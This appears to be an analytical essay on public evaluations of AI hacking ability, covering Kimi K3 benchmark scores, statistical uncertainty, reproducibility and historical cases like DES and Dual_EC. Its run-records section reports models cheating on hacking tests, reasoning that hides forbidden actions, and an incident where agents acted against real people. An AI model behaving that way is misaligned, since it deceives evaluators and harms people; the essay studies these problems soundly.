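Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment on July 23, while only a hosted version was available. They found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best recent models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average score of the leading American models on ExploitBench, which appears in a chart in the assessment:

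| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which it ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code. If it could do so with more than about 7% of similar flaws, it would probably have succeeded at least once. Its safeguards can't explain the result, since they blocked none of its attempts.

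Kimi K3 also took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On an unmonitored network, an attacker can fail nine times and keep trying, so a model well behind the frontier could still be dangerous to a weakly defended company. The evaluators reached a similar conclusion.

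The joint report doesn't estimate how many months behind Kimi K3 was, but AISI's earlier tests allow a rough guess. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same range with the same budget, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this test. That fits the four-to-seven-month gap AISI had found for other open-weight models.

### Which American models?

Readers have to take this indirect route because the joint report doesn't name the American models. It describes them only as the most "cyber-capable" ones and doesn't disclose how many there were. An average of 20 successes could come from two models with 20 each, or from one with 33 and another with 7. In the second case, Kimi K3 would be much closer to one leading American model than the average suggests.

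The missing names also make the score of 76% hard to explain. Only six days earlier, CAISI (2026) had published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which included ExploitBench scores for three named American models: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. No average of these scores can reach 76%.

The most likely explanation is that CAISI had added newer models, such as Mythos 5. But Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, and 19 points is a large difference. CAISI may also have changed its setup or scoring method. Counting the best of several runs instead of the average, for example, would raise every model's score. GLM-5.2's score did rise between the two reports, from 21.4% to 24.4%, and the standard error on the first figure was only 0.9 points. If CAISI made such a change, the scores in the two reports aren't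 comparable, and a reader who compared them would overestimate how fast American models had improved.

### An overall score from one benchmark

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its chart of models' overall hacking ability, based on ExploitBench alone. It combined results from several benchmarks for other models, but the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests it could run. CAISI disclosed this and drew a wider margin of error around the score.

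The wider margin allows for the small number of tasks. It doesn't allow for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at exploiting one browser engine. GLM-5.2 took two of CAISI's tests, so its results give an idea of how much this could matter. Converting each benchmark's percentages to CAISI's scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, is only approximate, but gives these gaps:

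| GLM-5.2's distance behind | On ExploitBench | On CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 140 points | about 65 points |
| GPT-5.5 | about 160 points | about 225 points |

Judged on ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.2 would look too far behind Opus 4.8 and too close to GPT-5.5. An overall score for Kimi K3 could be too high or too low, and the size of the error would depend on which American models CAISI compared it with. The simulated network results are more reassuring, because that test is very different and Kimi K3 also ranked between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on it.

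The evaluators called their results "preliminary" and said they came from a small set of benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, was less careful when he posted that the report showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited the country's innovators for its lead in frontier AI. The first claim is right about hacking, but CAISI and AISI had tested nothing else, and their report couldn't show why the American models were ahead. He also didn't mention Kimi K3's successful attack on the whole network, which matters more than the ranking to a company worried about its security.

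The Decoder connected the results to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable, meaning it trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained this way might be good at most subjects and weak at writing exploits. Kimi K3's results fit the accusation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had just done little training on exploits. They are therefore weak evidence of distillation, and the evaluators didn't present them as evidence of it.

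### Which results get published?

In early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's publications included evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The latest was of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Since the center took the name CAISI in June 2025, all its published evaluations appear to have focused mainly on Chinese models. Yet by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, many of them presumably of American models. Its last full public report on an American model seems to be the one on o1, from December 2024.

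There are innocent reasons for this. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results, but American companies share unreleased models under voluntary agreements and may expect confidentiality. CAISI also has instructions to assess adversaries' AI, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. But confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because AISI has published results for named models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including December's results from its Zero Energy range. Either the companies let AISI publish more, or CAISI chooses to publish less than it could.

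The selection doesn't seem to have made the published results wrong. CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability broadly matched AISI's. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private firm Irregular, reached much the same estimate, although it found GLM-5.2 less reliable than similar models. CAISI has also published some findings that an American official might not welcome, such as its judgment that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it. A finding that a Chinese model had overtaken the best American ones would be a harder test, and nobody outside the government can be sure that CAISI would be free to publish it.

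The more certain harm is to readers who want to know about American models. They could learn something from the comparison scores in the GLM-5.2 report, but not from those in the Kimi K3 report, which omits the names of the models compared.

AISI also publishes selectively. In July it announced that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed since 2025. The 2025 figure came from internal evaluations, and AISI described the July analysis as its first public one on the subject. Readers can't confirm that the gap narrowed because they can examine only how AISI measured the new figure.

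Developers may fill some of the gaps in the published reports. Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published scores on ExploitBench and on CyberGym, a large set of real flaws that a model has to trigger. It also withheld the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model. Companies have an incentive to overstate their models' abilities, but this is hard to do on a benchmark that others can run.

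### How much does secrecy explain?

Operational secrecy explains very little of what the reports leave out. Publishing the name of an American model, the number of attempts or the design of a simple scaffold wouldn't expose any agency's exploits or targets. The NSA's opinions on o1 are the omission most likely to have protected secrets, because an expert who explains why a puzzle is unrealistic may reveal how real operations work. But the puzzles were public, and the institute could probably have published a one-line verdict on their realism without the reasoning. The agencies may also have helped with other reports that don't mention them, and disclosing whether they did would do no harm in most cases.

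Safety is a better reason for leaving out the content of private tasks, because that content might help attackers. The British institute went further in 2024 and withheld all its biology findings from both joint reports. It didn't give a reason, but it told readers about the omission, so they couldn't mistake it for a lack of results.

Commercial terms could explain why the Kimi K3 report leaves some models unnamed. Those terms can't forbid naming models in all cases, because the week before, CAISI had named three American models that it tested with their outer safeguards off. The newer models may have come with stricter conditions. If so, CAISI could have said that an agreement prevented it from naming them.

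Haste explains some of the other omissions. The institutes admitted in 2024 that they had only limited time with each model before its release. They published on Kimi K3 within a week, before they could download the weights, and working that quickly meant relying on a single benchmark for the overall score. That was reasonable in July, when defenders needed a quick warning. Haste is a weaker excuse for CAISI's August 12 update of the page, which came more than two weeks after Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. The updated page still bases the overall score on ExploitBench alone, describes the weights as due in July, and doesn't list what changed.

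## Can anyone else check the results?

Even if an evaluator reported everything it did, readers would still have to trust its results unless someone else checked them. Another group can rerun the same test, which can show that a result came from chance or a faulty setup. It can also try a different test, which can show that the finding holds only for one set of tasks, or audit the records of the original runs, which can show that the model scored points without using the skill being tested.

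| What the checker needs | To rerun the test | To repeat the finding | To audit the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | identical | different but comparable | the originals, with solutions |
| Scaffold | identical | any good one | a full description |
| Model | the exact version | the same version, or close to it | none |
| Safeguards-off access | yes, if the evaluator had it | yes, if the evaluator had it | no |
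| Main cost | running the model and the test | building a new test | reviewers' time |

Outsiders have most of what they need to rerun CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. They can download the model, both hacking tests are public, and CAISI described its scaffold. But they can't rerun the tests of the American models used for comparison, because CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards off.

Zero Energy is much harder to rerun. Outsiders don't have the network, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, and it offers a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it monitors. Those users could test a model close to the one AISI tested, but not necessarily the same one. Money is a smaller obstacle, since eleven runs of GPT-6 Astra, the more expensive model, would cost about $4,700 at the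 median price.

Some outsiders get conditional access to models with the safeguards off. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Needing that approval meant METR wasn't fully independent of OpenAI.

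### What AISI has opened

AISI has released its testing software but not most of its tests. Anyone can use Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* confirms that the American center uses Inspect for its own evaluations. AISI and a group called Meridian Labs also built Inspect Scout, a free tool for searching the records of evaluation runs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says the center advised on Scout's features and contributed to a joint paper on the subject.

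Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but it also means a bug in Inspect could mislead both governments' evaluators in the same way. Outsiders can look for such bugs because the code is public.

Having the same software doesn't guarantee the same test, because small settings matter. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running a well-known programming benchmark with internet access while other evaluators had not. CAISI discovered this only by reading run records that the other evaluators had published. It also found that its instructions to models on two hacking tests left out some rules and made others too broad. Someone who reconstructed those instructions from a summary could easily get a different score.

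### The trouble with publishing a test

AISI could solve much of the problem by publishing its tasks, but later models might then learn the answers in training.

CAISI distinguishes this from solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer during the test. That can happen even if the test is newer than the model. Many Cybench puzzles, for example, come from past competitions whose contestants posted solutions. NIST cites a case in which models did about 15% worse without access to a site that hosted many benchmarks. An evaluator can prevent most solution contamination by cutting off the internet, but this doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

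Private tasks largely avoid both problems, but outsiders can't look for mistakes in them. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which mixes public and private tasks, several models got credit without exploiting the intended flaw. NIST reports that this happened in at least 4.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% on Cybench. CAISI's review covered only 15 of these tasks, so a loophole in one of them could change a model's score by almost 7 percentage points. The public benchmark's developers had closed several loopholes in their own version, and CAISI decided to adopt their fixes. If the whole benchmark had been private, CAISI would have had to find every loophole itself.

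CAISI suggests that evaluators publish the run records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret. An evaluator that can't publish any records can still describe its settings and how it searched for cheating. For example, AISI could release ten of its 96 narrow tasks this way. Readers could then judge whether those ten were well made, but they would have to trust that the other 86 were similar.

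AISI could also release tests that are now too easy for the best models. It would lose little information about the strongest models by publishing The Last Ones. However, it still uses that range to measure how far behind open-weight models are, and the developers of those models could train on it once it was public.

### How much could be luck?

A success rate based on ten attempts is a rough estimate. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. At the lower end, a model would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. For twelve successes in twelve attempts, the lower end is the value of *p* for which

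*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.74

(A one-sided calculation, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end, gives 78%.) These are the intervals for some of the published results:

| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
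| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Two intervals can overlap even when luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test does this by calculating how often two equally good models would differ by at least the observed amount. In the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, the best closed model completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one of ten. If the models were equally good, one of them would get seven or more of the eight successes only about 2% of the time.

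Here is the same calculation for several comparisons:

| Comparison | Result | Chance of so large a gap between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model and Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 7 of 10 and 1 of 10 | 2% |
| Next best closed model and Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 and 1 of 10 | 6% |
| Newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 37% |
| Newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 21% |

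Only the first of these gaps is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at long attacks is weak if we count only completed ranges. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on The Last Ones, up from three for the older version, but that improvement could easily be luck too.

Other results are more secure. Luck can't plausibly explain why the leading American models exploited an average of 20 ExploitBench flaws to run their own code, while Kimi K3 exploited none that way. For The Last Ones, CAISI reports the average number of steps completed, which uses more of the data than a count of full successes, but a reader would need the result of every run to work out how certain those averages are.

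Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, the chance of both failures being Sol's by luck would be 1 in 91. The success counts show no difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, because neither ever failed. GPT-6.2 Astra had a much shorter median time, but checking that difference requires the time of each run.

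All these figures account only for chance variation between runs on the same network or set of flaws, and more runs wouldn't show how a model would do on a different network or set of flaws.

### Reading the run records

More attempts also won't help if the model succeeds by cheating, which AISI defines as trying to reach a goal by going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules forbid. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating broke the rules of its hacking tests in some runs, or tried to. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone.

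The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that AISI ran each model 475 times. Five attempts at each of 95 narrow tasks would give that number.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
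| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

GPT-5.4 probably cheats more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be luck. The uncertainty is also larger than the intervals suggest, because a model that cheats once on a task may cheat on all five attempts. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cases and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

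Most scoring programs check only whether the model produced the right answer, so they count a successful cheat as a real solution. Suppose a model succeeds in 285 of 475 runs, a score of 60%. If 67 of those successes came from cheating, its real score would be 46%. Rerunning the test would not reveal the cheating, because the model would probably cheat at about the same rate again, so someone has to read what the model did.

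METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which tested software tasks rather than hacking, shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a score. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on its standard scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

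An auditor needs a complete record of the model's actions, because neither the model's answers about whether it cheated nor its written reasoning is a reliable guide. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The 2026 paper *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* also calls for complete records, and identifies missing context, such as the instructions or the outcome, as the most common obstacle to this kind of review.

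Records can also show that a score is too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 run records from AISI's tests, which found refusals and faulty tools. Many of the records were dozens of pages long, which is why evaluators now use AI to do much of the reading. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives guidance on building an AI system for this. CAISI recommends using several AI reviewers, telling them the intended solution and having people check what they flag.

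AISI reviews by hand the records behind the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review is a good reason to trust its scores more than those of an evaluator who never looked, but outsiders can't confirm its conclusion without the records. AISI has also missed problems at first. The incident in which agents acted against real people involved 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the investigation of the runs came after its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

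Public records help outsiders find errors. The programming benchmark that CAISI had run with internet access has an open archive of runs. When users found a loophole in the benchmark, they could use the archive to work out which scores the loophole had affected. A similar archive would be harder to keep for hacking evaluations, because the record of a successful run can contain a working attack.

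### Have other tests found the same thing?

AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 is less of an independent check than two separate assessments would be, because they published one set of results and a mistake in the setup would affect both institutes' conclusions. Their separate estimates of GLM-5.2's ability are better evidence because they came from mostly different tests, and they agreed with each other and with Irregular's estimate. AISI also checked whether its comparison depended on the token budget. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models on 70 tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt as it did on all 96 tasks with 50 million. The consistency is reassuring because the smaller set had only eight expert-level tasks.

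GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests, which supports part of the Zero Energy result. But the two models were about equally good at evading detection, with success rates of 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI, by contrast, thinks Zero Energy was hardened enough to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were harder, but nobody can check this without access to both tests.

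The most open alternative to AISI's ranges comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, plus 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. The team has published the tasks, the data and the software for running them. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build the benchmark. Some of the networks have antivirus software, decoys or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious behavior. Researchers can apparently add such a defender, which Zero Energy lacked, without an intelligence agency's help.

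Six models attempted the network tasks, each paired with a coding tool. These are the average success rates over three attempts:

| Model | Network tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 on AISI's expert puzzles. The two American models beat all four Chinese ones, as CAISI's reports suggest they would. This agreement is stronger evidence than another American study would be, because CAISI has a political reason to want this result and a Chinese university has no obvious one. But the tests compare combinations of model and tool, and the researchers excluded 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen is also small on the web tasks.

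AgentCyberRange also shows how misleading results from a single range can be. The best models took over nearly everything on some of its networks but got no further than the entry point on others. Results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web flaws over three attempts, but it found 14 of them in only one attempt. On one network, it used a ready-made tool in one attempt and failed to break into a server, then wrote its own exploit in another attempt and succeeded.

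But AgentCyberRange can't substitute for a rerun of Zero Energy, because it stops each attempt after two hours and the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five. AgentCyberRange may also become less useful over time because it is open. Its web tasks include 18 flaws that were zero-days when the researchers added them, and later models may learn about those flaws in training.

### Booz Allen's ranking

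Private firms also publish rankings. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index in August with scores for 18 models. Half of a model's score depends on finding flaws in programs without seeing the source code, and the other half on how far it gets in attacking a defended company network, both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen bases the scores on network and security logs, so a model can't gain points by claiming success.

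The firm has a commercial interest in readers believing that AI models are dangerous. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks. The firm has less obvious reason to favor one model over another, so the ranking may be more trustworthy than the warnings that come with it.

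The ranking only partly agrees with the government tests. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points. Grok-4.5 scored 49, GPT-5.6 Sol 46, Kimi K3 38 and GLM-5.2 37. On the network attack alone, GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 by 47 to 38, but AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 clearly better at attacking a network. The two networks may require different skills, or one of the results may be due to chance. Booz Allen says it repeated each test but not how many times, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

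The results also depend on the scaffold, the software that supports a model as it works. Booz Allen tested the models without one, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points. With an attack scaffold, it rivaled Mythos. The index's ranking could therefore be very different for an attacker with good software.

The report also seems to contradict itself on one result. It says that all nine leading models tested on a real, previously unseen flaw scored zero, but also that Anthropic's models found the flaw and Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web guesses that the zero refers to the scoring. The run records would show whether that is right.

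Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on October 28 and expanded it to 30 models. Claude Opus 5 took first place after gaining full control of the network in every attempt. The highest score by a Chinese model for attacking the network rose from 47 to 70, while the highest score by an American model was 86. But some American models refused to attack because the firm lacked special access to them, so we can't tell from their results how well they would do without safeguards.

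### Checking a classified benchmark

The NSA's classified benchmark is almost impossible for outsiders to rerun because they would need its tasks, a security clearance and a computer approved for secret material. Another agency with cleared staff could rerun it if the NSA agreed.

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it with public tasks, but they may have no NSA finding to compare their results with. If the list of covered frontier models became public, they could check whether those models did better on open ranges than models not on the list. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because the NSA might have made a mistake or be measuring something that the open ranges leave out.

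An audit is more practical, because a cleared auditor could read the NSA's run records without getting access to the model or repeating the attack. The records are worth checking because a model can cheat even on a secret test. CAISI's advice for tests that can't be published would also work here. The NSA could disclose how many attempts it gave each model, what kind of scaffold it used and whether anyone had read the records for cheating, without revealing any tasks.

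## What happened when secret expertise was used for public judgements before?

In 1993, after years of suspicion about the NSA's part in public encryption, the US government had outsiders with security clearances study a secret cipher and report to the public. Encryption is a useful precedent because many of the secrets eventually came out, so we can compare what officials promised with what was true. Britain's scrutiny of Huawei equipment and an American filter for nuclear questions are more recent, but outsiders have had less chance to check them.

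### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972, the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, decided the country needed a commercial encryption standard. It asked the NSA for help because the agency had almost all the serious expertise. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that the NSA chose not to submit its own cipher, expecting that people wouldn't trust it. IBM submitted a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

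Critics worried about the 56-bit key, which was shorter than IBM had first planned. They also worried about the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that provide much of the cipher's strength. IBM published the tables but not all the rules it had used to design them. Some people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) is a short public summary of a classified investigation. The committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Readers could not check these findings against the full study, which stayed secret. According to the summary, IBM said it had kept silent because the NSA had asked it not to discuss some of what the agency's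 tests had revealed.

The committee seems to have been right about the S-boxes. Around 1990, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then uses the differences between the results to work out the key. DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who had worked on the design, revealed that IBM's team knew about the method by 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA because publishing the design rules would have revealed the method to other countries.

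Credit for the design is harder to assign. Coppersmith describes it as IBM's work, with technical advice from the NSA. The NSA's own declassified history, which SolarSPELL quotes, says the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables.

According to the same history, the NSA wanted a 48-bit key and IBM wanted 64 bits, so they compromised on 56. In 1998, a $250,000 machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cracked a DES message in 56 hours (Landau). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a similar search at the same speed would have taken about 20 months with a 64-bit key and about 13 minutes with a 48-bit key.

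The NSA's secret knowledge helped protect DES against a sophisticated attack, but the agency's advice on key length made a simple attack easier. Outsiders could judge the key length from the start, and some objected to it in the 1970s, but it took them well over a decade to learn that the S-boxes were good.

### Skipjack

By 1993, the US government wanted companies to use encryption that the police could read with a court order. Its Clipper chip used a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack, and two government agencies would each hold part of the key to every device. People were unlikely to trust a cipher they couldn't examine, so the White House offered outside experts access to the details. NIST invited 11 people, who had to obtain security clearances, and six declined.

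The other five reviewers first met on June 21 and published their conclusions on July 28 in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's attempts to break it. The reviewers ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff, checked whether Skipjack was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, and compared it with ciphers that protect classified data. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take years of work, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own process.

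Some of the reviewers already had ties to the chip or the NSA. David Maher worked for AT&T and was helping to put the chip into one of its telephone devices. Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, and Walter Tuchman had worked with the agency on DES. Their experience helped them understand the cipher quickly, but it also gave skeptics a reason to discount their approval.

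The reviewers concluded that there was "no significant risk" of anyone finding a shortcut that would break Skipjack, and that its strength didn't depend on keeping it secret. The government still kept it secret because publication would have revealed NSA design techniques and let people build compatible devices whose messages the police couldn't read.

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues released their first analysis, *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). A week later they described an efficient attack on a version with 3 of its 320 XOR operations removed (XOR is a simple way of combining bits). The attack needed only 512 chosen messages (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*).

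That attack doesn't work on the real cipher. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) came closer. Skipjack scrambles each message in 32 rounds, and the paper shows how to recover the key to a 31-round version faster than by trying every key. An attack can meet that standard and still be far too slow to use. The reviewers' conclusion about shortcuts has held up, but Skipjack has a safety margin of only one round against this method. Readers could not estimate that margin from the reviewers' report, and the margin matters because attacks tend to improve.

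The reviewers' estimate for brute force, or trying every key, has aged less well. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than a DES key. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key will cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993 after

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

The arithmetic is right, but the reviewers also inferred that brute force posed no significant risk for 30 to 40 years, partly because nobody had shown that they could break DES. A machine broke it only five years later, in 1998. Scaling that machine up to attack Skipjack would have cost about $4 trillion that year. If prices fell as the reviewers assumed, it would cost about $10 million in 2026, which many governments could afford. The reviewers made this mistake using public information, so anyone could have challenged it in 1993.

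The review also left out the arrangements for police access, which the five experts deferred to a later report. Many critics objected to those arrangements more than to the cipher. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat the police access by forging the data it depended on. Reassurance about Skipjack was of little use to people who didn't want the government to hold their keys, and the scheme failed.

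### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA's next controversial contribution was a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. NIST included the method, called Dual_EC_DRBG, in its guidelines in 2006. Anyone who can predict these numbers can break most of the encryption that relies on them.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and the NSA supplied both. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*. It uses the point *sQ* to produce its output and the point *sP* to produce its next secret number. Suppose someone knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. They can reconstruct *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *e*:

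*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

This gives them the next secret number, from which they can calculate all the later output. If *P* and *Q* are random points, finding *e* is practically impossible, but whoever supplied the points could have chosen *e* first and calculated *P* from it.

Researchers pointed out this possibility in 2005. In 2006, others showed that the output wasn't quite random. NIST could have fixed that flaw by throwing away more bits of each output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use, but the NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary. NIST let companies generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's, and products had to include the NSA's points to pass its validation program. When Bruce Schneier warned about a trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

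In September 2013, news organizations published documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. More than 50 validated products or components already included it, and some versions of a software library from the company RSA used it by default.

NIST (2014) contains the resulting outside review, with individual reports from a panel of experts who disagreed somewhat about the NSA's intentions. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it "highly likely" that the agency had created a trapdoor, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that it had deliberately tried to weaken the generator. Both criticized NIST for failing to exercise its own judgment.

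NIST had no specialist in the elliptic curves involved, so its staff had deferred to the NSA. One employee told the panel that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardize something that could have one. NIST could have answered that second question without any secret information. As Felten pointed out, it could also have chosen new points at random in a public ceremony.

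The advisory committee that oversaw the review concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It recommended hiring more experts, keeping better public records and using open competitions where appropriate. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) describes the successful open competition that NIST had already held to replace DES, with the cooperation of industry and academia.

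Even during the review, NIST couldn't give the panel its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had checked it. NIST later published a large set of records, along with its formal agreement with the NSA (NIST).

The DES S-boxes in 1977 and the Dual_EC points in 2006 looked much the same to an outsider. Both were sets of numbers in public algorithms, and the NSA didn't want to explain where they came from. The S-boxes made DES stronger, but the Dual_EC points probably contained a trapdoor. Someone who trusted the NSA about Dual_EC because it had been right about DES would have made a serious mistake.

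### The Huawei centre

Huawei paid for a center in Banbury, England, to look for security problems in the company's telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre answered to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Commsrisk. Capacity Media reports that the head of the NCSC, Ciaran Martin, chaired its oversight board. Huawei shared commercial secrets with the center, the NCSC contributed its knowledge of threats, and the public got an annual report.

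The early reports were reassuring. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the center had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* could provide "only limited assurance" of this, because the center had found problems in the way Huawei engineered its products. The report still concluded that the center had done its technical work properly.

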